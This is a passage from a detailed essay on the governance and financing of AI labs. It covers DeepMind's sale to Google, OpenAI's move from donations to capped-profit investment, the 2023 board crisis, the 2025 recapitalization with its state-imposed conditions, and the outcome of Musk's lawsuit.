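The case for the sale rests on the research Google funded. Between 2014 and 2023 Google covered losses that no venture fund of the time would have accepted, and it let DeepMind spend years on Go and protein structure prediction. A company that had to raise money every eighteen months would probably have dropped AlphaFold or never started it, because investors at each round would have asked who would pay for it. DeepMind eventually gave AlphaFold's predictions to scientists for free.

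The LessWrong reviewer argues that it was possible, though hard, to do without a parent company, because OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enormous sums as independent companies. But both raised most of their money after it was clear that language models could earn revenue, whereas DeepMind in early 2014 had a program that played Atari games. OpenAI also found donations inadequate within a few years and turned to Microsoft. Musk's rejected offer does not look like a lost chance at independence either, because he later merged his own AI company into a much larger group.

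Patience also had drawbacks. The Millicosm reviewer argues that Hassabis used his freedom to spread the lab across weather prediction, theorem proving and other scientific bets while competitors concentrated on language models, and blames him more than Google for this. By 2026 Google's models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the purpose of being at the frontier was to influence how AGI arrives, ten years of excellent science did not fully serve it. That judgment depends on which part of the mission one cares about, because AlphaFold plainly benefited humanity, whoever wins the race in language models.

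Google kept the promise to DeepMind that suited its business and dropped those that came to conflict with it. DeepMind is still in London, which was little burden to Google and helped it recruit in Europe. But the ethics board faded away, DeepMind's operational independence ended with the merger, and Google dropped the limit on military use once it wanted military contracts. None of this required bad faith. The people who had made the promises moved on, their successors were worried about competitors, and no one had the power to hold them to the old terms.

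DeepMind's research probably did not require the promises to lapse, though some defenders of the sale treat that as a necessary sacrifice. Google wanted DeepMind's people in 2014 and was bidding against Facebook for them. An outside trustee with the right to sue over military use, or a clause returning some of the intellectual property if Google dissolved the ethics board, might have lowered the price without ending the deal. The founders had already shown that they would take less money for better conditions. They could have asked for a means of enforcement before the sale, while Google still had a rival bidder.

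## OpenAI from donations to capped-profit investment, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders set out in December 2015 to build AGI without investors. By 2019 they had decided that donations would never cover the cost, so they set up a company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Its investors could earn up to a hundred times their money but could not vote out the board. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

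Much of the evidence for these years comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity Musk had helped found, and lost in May 2026 (KTVU, *Live updates*). The case made hundreds of private emails, texts and notes public. Each side publicized the passages that helped it, so the documents are better evidence of what people proposed than of why they proposed it.

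### A billion dollars announced, $135 million received

Altman was running the startup incubator Y Combinator at the time, and Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, left Google to lead the research. The three set up OpenAI with Musk and others as a nonprofit, so that the work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and announced that a group of funders had committed $1 billion.

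Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that such a small figure would sound hopeless, proposed announcing $1 billion, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total is about $135 million, or 14% of the announced sum.

Musk testified that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and argued that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes the $1 billion as Musk's own pledge. The launch announcement attributed it to all the funders together, though Musk's private offer to make up any shortfall came close to pledging the full amount himself.

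Cloud companies also gave OpenAI computing time. Court filings reviewed by the technology site GeekWire show that Amazon sold OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million, and that in 2016 Altman negotiated a $50 million computing donation from Microsoft, spread over three years. Microsoft hoped that a famous customer would improve the reputation of its cloud service, Azure, but it stopped being generous when the computing cost more than the publicity was worth. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a program to play the video game Dota 2, and a Microsoft executive replied that the price "frankly makes it a non-starter".

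### The 2017 estimates

The Dota project changed how much the founders thought AGI would cost. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that almost all progress came from running large experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster of machines a competitive lab needed had grown 10 to 100 times. A month later he proposed going from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially. He thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", according to emails published by OpenAI (2024).

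Donors could have paid for the 5,000 processors, but raising $10 billion from them would have been much harder. According to Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk predicted that donors who saw the figure would "run to the hills". Musk also complained that he had never expected to supply 70% of the cash. Sutskever's estimate proved far too low, since OpenAI's plans in July 2026 called for more than 80 times as much over five years.

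In 2018, OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in donations but got just under $50 million, according to Altman's testimony, reported in The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Brockman had seen the reason by January of that year, when he told Musk that the people he was meeting had an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments". They had the money and believed in the project, but would give large sums only in return for a share of the proceeds.

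### The fight over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders, including Musk, were planning a for-profit company. They quarrelled over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with 50 to 60% of the equity and the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders together would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members and his influence fell to about a quarter. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the planned business.

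Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. Then, on September 20, they wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had worried that Hassabis would use DeepMind to become a dictator, and they saw no sense in letting Musk do the same. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman testified that Musk had refused to sign a promise to give up control later. When his co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk said perhaps control should pass to his children (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

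Musk told the jury that the others had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as much of the stock as possible. An email from Brockman and Sutskever gives him some support. They admitted in it that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pushed harder on control. In November Brockman wrote in his journal that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI answers that Brockman was weighing whether to accept Musk's conditions for staying a nonprofit, and that he never accepted them. The founders were probably motivated both by money and by fear of one man controlling AGI. They had good reason for that fear, and they also stood to own more of the company without Musk.

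Musk's donations gave him no shares but a good deal of power. He had been giving $5 million a quarter, and OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that he stopped in the middle of the negotiations (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime. A nonprofit that gets most of its cash from one person can depend on him about as much as a company depends on a majority shareholder, with no contract defining what he may demand.

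Musk next proposed that OpenAI get a rich parent company, as DeepMind had. It would join Tesla, his carmaker, and immediately get a budget of $1 billion. In early 2018 he forwarded an email recommending that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Robertson (2026) identifies its author as Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Tesla had hired away from OpenAI. When discussing a possible purchase of a chip company through Tesla, Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that Tesla had a duty to maximize its shareholders' return. OpenAI's staff also did not want to work at Tesla. The founders also considered raising $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, which Musk at first supported but then rejected because he thought it would ruin OpenAI's credibility.

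Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI did need that much money, but its chances of raising it were better than he thought.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work, share in the returns and mostly stay out of management. Microsoft joined the partnership in July.

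| Party | Position | Claim on profits | Say in decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | General partner | Everything above the caps | Control through its board |
| OpenAI LP | Operating company, with about 100 staff | Pays the other parties | Carries out the board's policy |
| First investors | Limited partners | Up to 100 times their investment | No vote on directors |
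| Employees | Limited partners | Capped equity | No vote on directors |
| Microsoft | Limited partner and cloud supplier | Capped at a multiple it did not disclose | Veto over some major decisions |

When OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit company, it described several measures to protect the nonprofit board's control from investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests might conflict, such as payouts. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if this meant losing their whole stake. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

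A partnership suited this purpose because Delaware lets partners contract out of most of the duties that directors of an ordinary corporation owe its stockholders. OpenAI's directors could therefore put the mission first with less risk of losing a lawsuit than craigslist's owners had faced. On paper, this also gave the mission more priority than a public benefit corporation would have, because directors of such a corporation must balance the mission against profit.

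OpenAI kept similar terms when it replaced the partnership with limited liability companies. The April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), one of these companies, warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. OpenAI also advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", although investors, unlike most donors, could hope to get back a hundred times what they put in.

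### How the cap worked

Suppose an investor in the first round put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times that amount:

- The most the investor could ever receive was $10 million × 100 = $1 billion.
- If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor got $1 billion and the nonprofit got the remaining $2 billion.
- If it would have paid $200 million, the investor kept all of it and the cap made no difference.

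The nonprofit would therefore receive money under the cap only if OpenAI became one of the best investments ever made. OpenAI thought this quite possible, and argued that AGI would be worth so much more than the caps that most of the value would go to humanity. The first investors, including Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, had taken the largest risk, and OpenAI said it expected to offer later investors lower multiples.

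OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately. By 2021 Altman was describing the multiple as single-digit. A lower multiple could still mean a much larger payout, because later investors put in far more money. With a cap of seven times, a $10 billion investment could return $70 billion, seventy times the $1 billion maximum for an investor who put in $10 million.

The cap also did little to change what investors wanted before they reached it. An investor who has made three times their money and may make a hundred times wants growth as much as an ordinary shareholder does. A cap reduces the reward for extreme success, so it might make investors less keen to race for the very largest profits, but OpenAI was nowhere near profits of that size in 2019.

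Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that July that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from selling OpenAI computing power, which the cap did not cover.

### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft invested in three steps. Quartz (2026) lists them as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

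In return for its first $1 billion investment, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial license to its technology. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out that some of the cash might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. Brockman told him that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology, and would refuse if a license went against the mission. Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it.

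A less visible term gave Microsoft more power. Limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money had to approve changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which implies that everyone else had put in less than $200 million. Microsoft could therefore veto any of these decisions, although it could not elect any directors.

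Microsoft's second investment was not announced until 2023. While negotiating it, Altman wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2019 OpenAI had said it could build the most value by working on new technology rather than commercial products. By 2022 the most-cited goal inside the company was $100 million of revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders considered this revenue necessary to justify the next investment. Microsoft could change OpenAI's priorities without a vote because OpenAI needed more of its money.

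The $10 billion followed in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. While the deal was under discussion, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its investment, and then a share of profits up to a cap. Working from an outline of the deal, Fortune (2023) put Microsoft's total return at $105 billion, adding $92 billion of capped profit to the $13 billion invested. A memo to Microsoft's board, shown at the trial, instead gives $92 billion as the whole expected return.

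The memo also had a footnote. According to California Insider, the $92 billion would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it off. Leaving inflation aside:

- $92 billion ÷ $13 billion is about 7 times the investment.
- After four annual increases, $92 billion × 1.2⁴ is about $191 billion, or nearly 15 times.

The cap on Microsoft's return grew by a fifth every year, much like interest on a debt, so if OpenAI took longer to pay, it would owe Microsoft more and the nonprofit would wait longer for its share. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in court that the return could just as easily have been zero (GeekWire). Microsoft was entitled to a high return for that risk, but by 2023 the cap had become more a negotiated price for capital than a limit set by the mission. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025.

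The license did not cover AGI, which OpenAI defined as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when such a system existed, and declaring that it did would have cut Microsoft off from later models. The clause was meant to ensure that no corporation owned the most powerful technology.

The AGI clause would have been very hard to use. The definition of AGI left room for years of argument, and Microsoft owned the computers on which any AGI would run. The board would have had to take the most valuable part of the deal away from its largest investor while still relying on that investor for servers. The board never tried, and Willison (2026) concluded from the terms the two companies agreed to in April 2026 that the clause was dead.

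### Five days in November 2023

By the fall of 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Investors could not elect or remove any of them, and Microsoft's veto did not cover the choice of chief executive.

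The staff had a lot of money at stake that month. The venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing a tender offer for employees' shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion valuation in an offer earlier that year. For many employees, it would be the first chance to sell their equity for a very large sum.

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner told Murati, the chief technology officer, that they were dismissing Altman and wanted her to replace him temporarily. They did not consult Microsoft or the other investors.

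Murati called Nadella on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon that he was fired. In its public statement, the board explained little beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director, and within hours he and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned from the company. Microsoft's stock fell, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard that a "whole horde" of employees were promising Altman that they would leave too.

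Microsoft spent Saturday preparing an alternative. That evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who had the papers ready to create a new subsidiary on Monday morning. Microsoft calculated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, including enough to match the equity they would give up.

By Sunday the board had replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later testified that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that the worst would have been for them to join a competitor.

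On Monday, OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted on Friday to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it.

The risk of losing unvested equity normally discourages employees from leaving a startup. But Microsoft was prepared to compensate OpenAI's employees for that loss, and equity in an OpenAI without staff might be worth nothing. Outside investors were already pulling out of purchases of employee shares and considering writing their stakes down to zero.

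On Tuesday, Altman and his allies asked Microsoft for its opinion of candidates for the new board. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, formerly of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, formerly on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors. He testified that OpenAI could have ignored his advice. Smith thought the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Altman said he could accept him. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

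### Whether formal control could have held

Within a month of the week's events, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even inventive corporate structures struggle to restrain the profit motive. He also warns, in a passage quoted by Board Agenda (2023), that if AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He thinks governments will have to regulate the danger themselves.

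*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) gives a fuller account of how the board lost. It starts from a theory about public companies by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. If a bidder plans to make a clean company more profitable by letting it pollute, a shareholder who dislikes pollution may as well accept the high price, because a few shares will not decide the takeover. Managers who foresee this start polluting first, to keep the share price up and bidders away. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift.

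OpenAI had no scattered public shareholders and no hostile bidder in 2023, so the *Review*'s article describes a different mechanism. A startup needs scarce researchers and computing power but has little cash, so it pays for them partly with claims on future profits. An employee on a plain salary, or a supplier awaiting payment, usually prefers a stable company. If they hold large stakes, both gain from riskier, more profitable choices. They can also stop work or withdraw the servers, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do. The article calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" and argues that OpenAI guarded against shareholders while giving the same profit motive to people with more leverage.

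The article is convincing about leverage, because the board had every legal right it needed and still had almost no company to govern within four days. Motives are harder to establish, and the article's account of them is avowedly speculative. Senior researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and some of those who signed the letter surely did so out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence. The 2022 revenue target is better evidence of drift, because Microsoft's money changed what OpenAI worked on without any crisis.

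Others blame the directors more than the structure. Nadella testified that the dismissal looked like "amateur city" (The American Bazaar), and though he was hardly neutral, the record shows that the board prepared poorly. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns for about a year, yet the board gave its interim chief executive less than a day's notice and lost her support over the weekend. The board also offered employees no examples of what Altman had done.

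The board had reasons it could have given for firing Altman. Former directors later testified to a pattern of behavior concerning his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, and Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If employees had heard this on the Friday he was fired, they might have been less certain that the board was destroying their company for no reason. The directors could also have agreed on a successor who would stay, spoken to Nadella in confidence, and waited until Thrive had paid for the employees' shares.

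With better preparation, the board might well have made the dismissal last, since investors often accept the removal of a chief executive whom a board no longer trusts. But most of that preparation would have involved winning over people who had no say according to the documents. A board that wanted to hold back a profitable model because it was dangerous would face a harder task, because explaining the decision clearly would also show employees and Microsoft how much money they were about to lose. The 2023 board was not attempting this, so its defeat does not prove that such a board would fail, but it gives little reason for confidence that one would succeed.

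Investors could draw a different lesson, that directors whom shareholders did not elect can endanger their money. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) treats these directors' power as such a danger. According to a summary of the paper's argument in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026), investors in such companies supply the capital but don't have the final say on how management weighs profit against the mission. For five days in 2023, OpenAI's backers faced losing nearly everything they had invested because of a board decision they could not vote on. Thrive went ahead with its purchase in February 2024, at a valuation of $80 billion, after most of the directors who made that decision had left.

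## OpenAI's recapitalization and its investors since 2024

After the board crisis of November 2023, investors were still eager to fund OpenAI, but only if they got ordinary shares instead of capped ones. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company, then dropped that part of the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The recapitalization it completed in October 2025 abolished the profit caps, gave the nonprofit 26% of the company and let the nonprofit keep the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI raised at least $133 billion more over the next year or so, but by December 2026 it was struggling to finish a funding round and had postponed its stock market listing.

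### Money with a condition attached

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors bought convertible notes, which would turn into shares once OpenAI became a for-profit company and removed the limits on returns. If this did not happen within two years, the investment would become debt. OpenAI was spending the money on computing, so it could not easily have repaid it.

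SoftBank set a similar condition in 2025. It promised up to $40 billion but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In October, it approved the last $22.5 billion of its own share on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Keegan adds that missing the deadline could also have wrecked OpenAI's strained partnership with Microsoft.

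Investors wanted the caps removed partly because OpenAI had negotiated a different one with each of them. Two people who had each invested $10 million could hold stakes of different value, and a new investor could hardly tell what either was worth. This would have been even harder for stock market investors, whom OpenAI expected to need. Altman told reporters in October 2025 that a listing was "the most likely path", given how much capital the company would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

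None of these investors could vote out a director, but they could push the board to change the company's structure by threatening to withhold money OpenAI had already planned to spend. The deadline also strengthened the regulators' position, because OpenAI needed them to decide by the end of the year not to object.

### Two plans for the nonprofit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and spend its money on "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Press reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion.

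The consumer group Public Citizen had been arguing that OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to a premium for giving up control. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, estimated this premium alone at $30 billion or more, The Markup (2025) reported. That is about a fifth of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation, close to the usual premium for control. Weissman also thought the nonprofit's board was already "not exerting any meaningful authority over the for profit".

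In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but the offer was more than three times the reported $30 billion value of the nonprofit's stake, which made that valuation harder to defend. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover.

A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called the petition's claims "serious misconceptions". By then the company had already changed its plan, announcing on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control but that it would still remove the profit caps.

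Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, says she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, prompted the reversal. They had the power to do so because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with assets in California, and a state's attorney general supervises charities on behalf of their beneficiaries. Delaware considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances.

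*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest lawyers, compares OpenAI's old structure with the first proposal and the outcome. The table adds the plan as it stood between May and September 2025, when OpenAI promised the nonprofit a stake of more than $100 billion.

| | Old structure | December 2024 proposal | May to September 2025 | October 2025 outcome |
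| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Kept, details open | Appoints directors, can veto on safety |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Details open | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19% | More than $100 billion | 26%, or $130 billion, plus a warrant |
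| Profit caps | Yes | Not mentioned | Abolished | Abolished |

### What the nonprofit gained and lost

The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025, and valued the company at $500 billion. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors got the remaining 47%. All of them now hold stock with no cap on returns.

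The Foundation also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price has risen by then, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this as "significant additional equity" but gives no number.

An outsider cannot say exactly what the Foundation gave up, because OpenAI has never published the total of the old caps. The trade is easier to see with assumed totals. Suppose the nonprofit used to own 2% of the company, and that the caps let everyone else take at most $1 trillion or, in a second case, $3 trillion. Suppose also that the company eventually pays out its whole value. Leaving aside the warrant and any later share sales, the nonprofit would receive:

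| Company value | Old structure, caps of $1 trillion | Old structure, caps of $3 trillion | New 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $2 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

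If the caps add up to C, the nonprofit gets the same amount under the old and new structures when the company's value, V, satisfies V − C = 0.26V, so V is about 1.35 times C. That is $1.35 trillion if the caps total $1 trillion and $4.05 trillion if they total $3 trillion. The nonprofit does better under the new structure below that value, often by a great deal, and worse above it. The warrant reduces the loss, but if the caps total $1 trillion and the company is worth $5 trillion, the warrant would have to be worth $2.7 trillion, over half the company, to cover it.

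The new stake also lets the Foundation raise money much sooner by selling shares, an advantage that the table leaves out. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's large payout came after everyone else's. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, stresses that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If AGI is dangerous, money to prepare for it is more useful before it arrives. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

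Shortly before the deal closed, Mowshowitz argued that a sale at fair value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. He said the nonprofit was selling its claim on the futures in which AGI goes well and the company is worth trillions, and that "they shouldn't sell it cheap". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports both his argument and OpenAI's reply that the warrant covers those futures. OpenAI also says that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

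How good the deal was depends on how likely OpenAI is to become worth several trillion dollars. The investors' insistence on removing the caps is some evidence that they thought this possible, because people rarely bargain hard to remove a limit they never expect to reach. It isn't proof, because they also wanted shares that were simple to trade. But OpenAI had said publicly for years that AGI might be worth far more than the caps, and the nonprofit sold its claim on that excess for a warrant of undisclosed size. Moelis may have seen enough to judge the price, but nobody has published its analysis.

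Weissman's case for a control premium weakened after May 2025, because the nonprofit was no longer giving up all its control. Public Citizen still opposed the deal. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked both officials to reject a $100 billion stake and argued that the whole enterprise had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

### The states' conditions

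Neither attorney general formally approved the recapitalization. Each agreed not to object, on conditions that largely overlap. Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's are in a signed agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Both states require the following:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
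- The company has the same mission as the Foundation, and uses the principles in the OpenAI Charter to carry it out.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
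- The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must stay off the company's board.
- The Foundation can use the company's research, models and staff for its own work.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about major changes in governance.

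California's agreement also contains these terms, many of which have counterparts in Delaware's full statement:

- The Foundation holds its powers through a special share class, Class N, and only its own board can decide to give these shares up.
- The Foundation must approve in writing any change to the company's mission or governance guidelines, a sale of the company or its material assets, new Class N shares, most new shares that vote on directors, and changes that would particularly harm the Class N holder.
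- A contract must give the safety committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- If the Foundation and the company disagree about what support the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company provides it free of charge.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and that board judges who qualifies.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense.
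- The company must report publicly on its mission every year. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- People who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.
- OpenAI must keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others, and keep both headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties.
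- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions goes well beyond the balancing that ordinary benefit-corporation law requires. Because the rule is in the company's charter, a stockholder would have a hard time suing directors who refused a profitable release on safety grounds. Two public officials can also go to court to enforce the conditions, and Jennings has said her office is "not shy" about doing so. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, had a contract that, as far as anyone knows, only Google's own subsidiary could have enforced.

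But much of what a lab does falls outside the rule. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, and it doesn't clearly cover advertising, prices or the choice of what to research either. The directors may weigh profit on those matters, as in any other benefit corporation. Even the safety committee's powers are partly unclear, because California's agreement refers to a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published.

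The two boards also have nearly the same members. When the deal closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so using the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors would mostly have meant dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain warns that this power would become "effectively meaningless" if people on both boards came to put the company first. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

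Stockholders also have some power over the board. The company's charter lets them remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the Foundation held 26%, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to remove a director it supported. That percentage falls each time OpenAI sells new shares and dilutes the Foundation's stake. The Foundation can appoint replacements, but directors who want to stay on the board now have to satisfy both the Foundation and the other stockholders.

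Not For Private Gain considers the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. It warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed in the decisions where its committee is supposed to be cautious. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and the paper calls the absence of that right from the new structure "a poignant loss". CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar concerns from other experts and advocates. Bonta answered that his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI".

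### Microsoft's new terms

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of OpenAI's profits, which had complicated the restructuring (The Decoder). It exchanged this claim for a stake worth about $135 billion at the October 2025 valuation, roughly ten times what it had invested. The stake was already worth more than the original cap on Microsoft's return, which the 2023 board memo projected at $92 billion before annual increases.

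The two companies also rewrote their commercial agreement:

- OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
- Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity.
- Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI arrives, whichever comes first.
- Its rights to OpenAI's models and products run to 2032 and now cover models built after AGI, but not consumer hardware.
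- A panel of independent experts now has to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

Fortune (2025) describes the end of exclusivity as a concession by Microsoft. Four months later, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion. It would have had much less reason to invest if OpenAI still had to buy its computing from a competitor.

The nonprofit lost more from the changes to the AGI terms. The old clause, though hard to use, had given the board one way to keep the most powerful models away from a commercial partner. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended the deal again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether anyone had reached AGI.

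### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could still have undone the recapitalization. He asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and order $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, including the one against Microsoft. The jury did not reach the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). No court has decided whether the founders created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI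 betrayed it.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. For investors, the dismissal was nearly as good as a win on the merits because it removed the most immediate threat to their shares. But it gave little guidance on what a lab owes the donors who funded its early years.

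### Suppliers as investors

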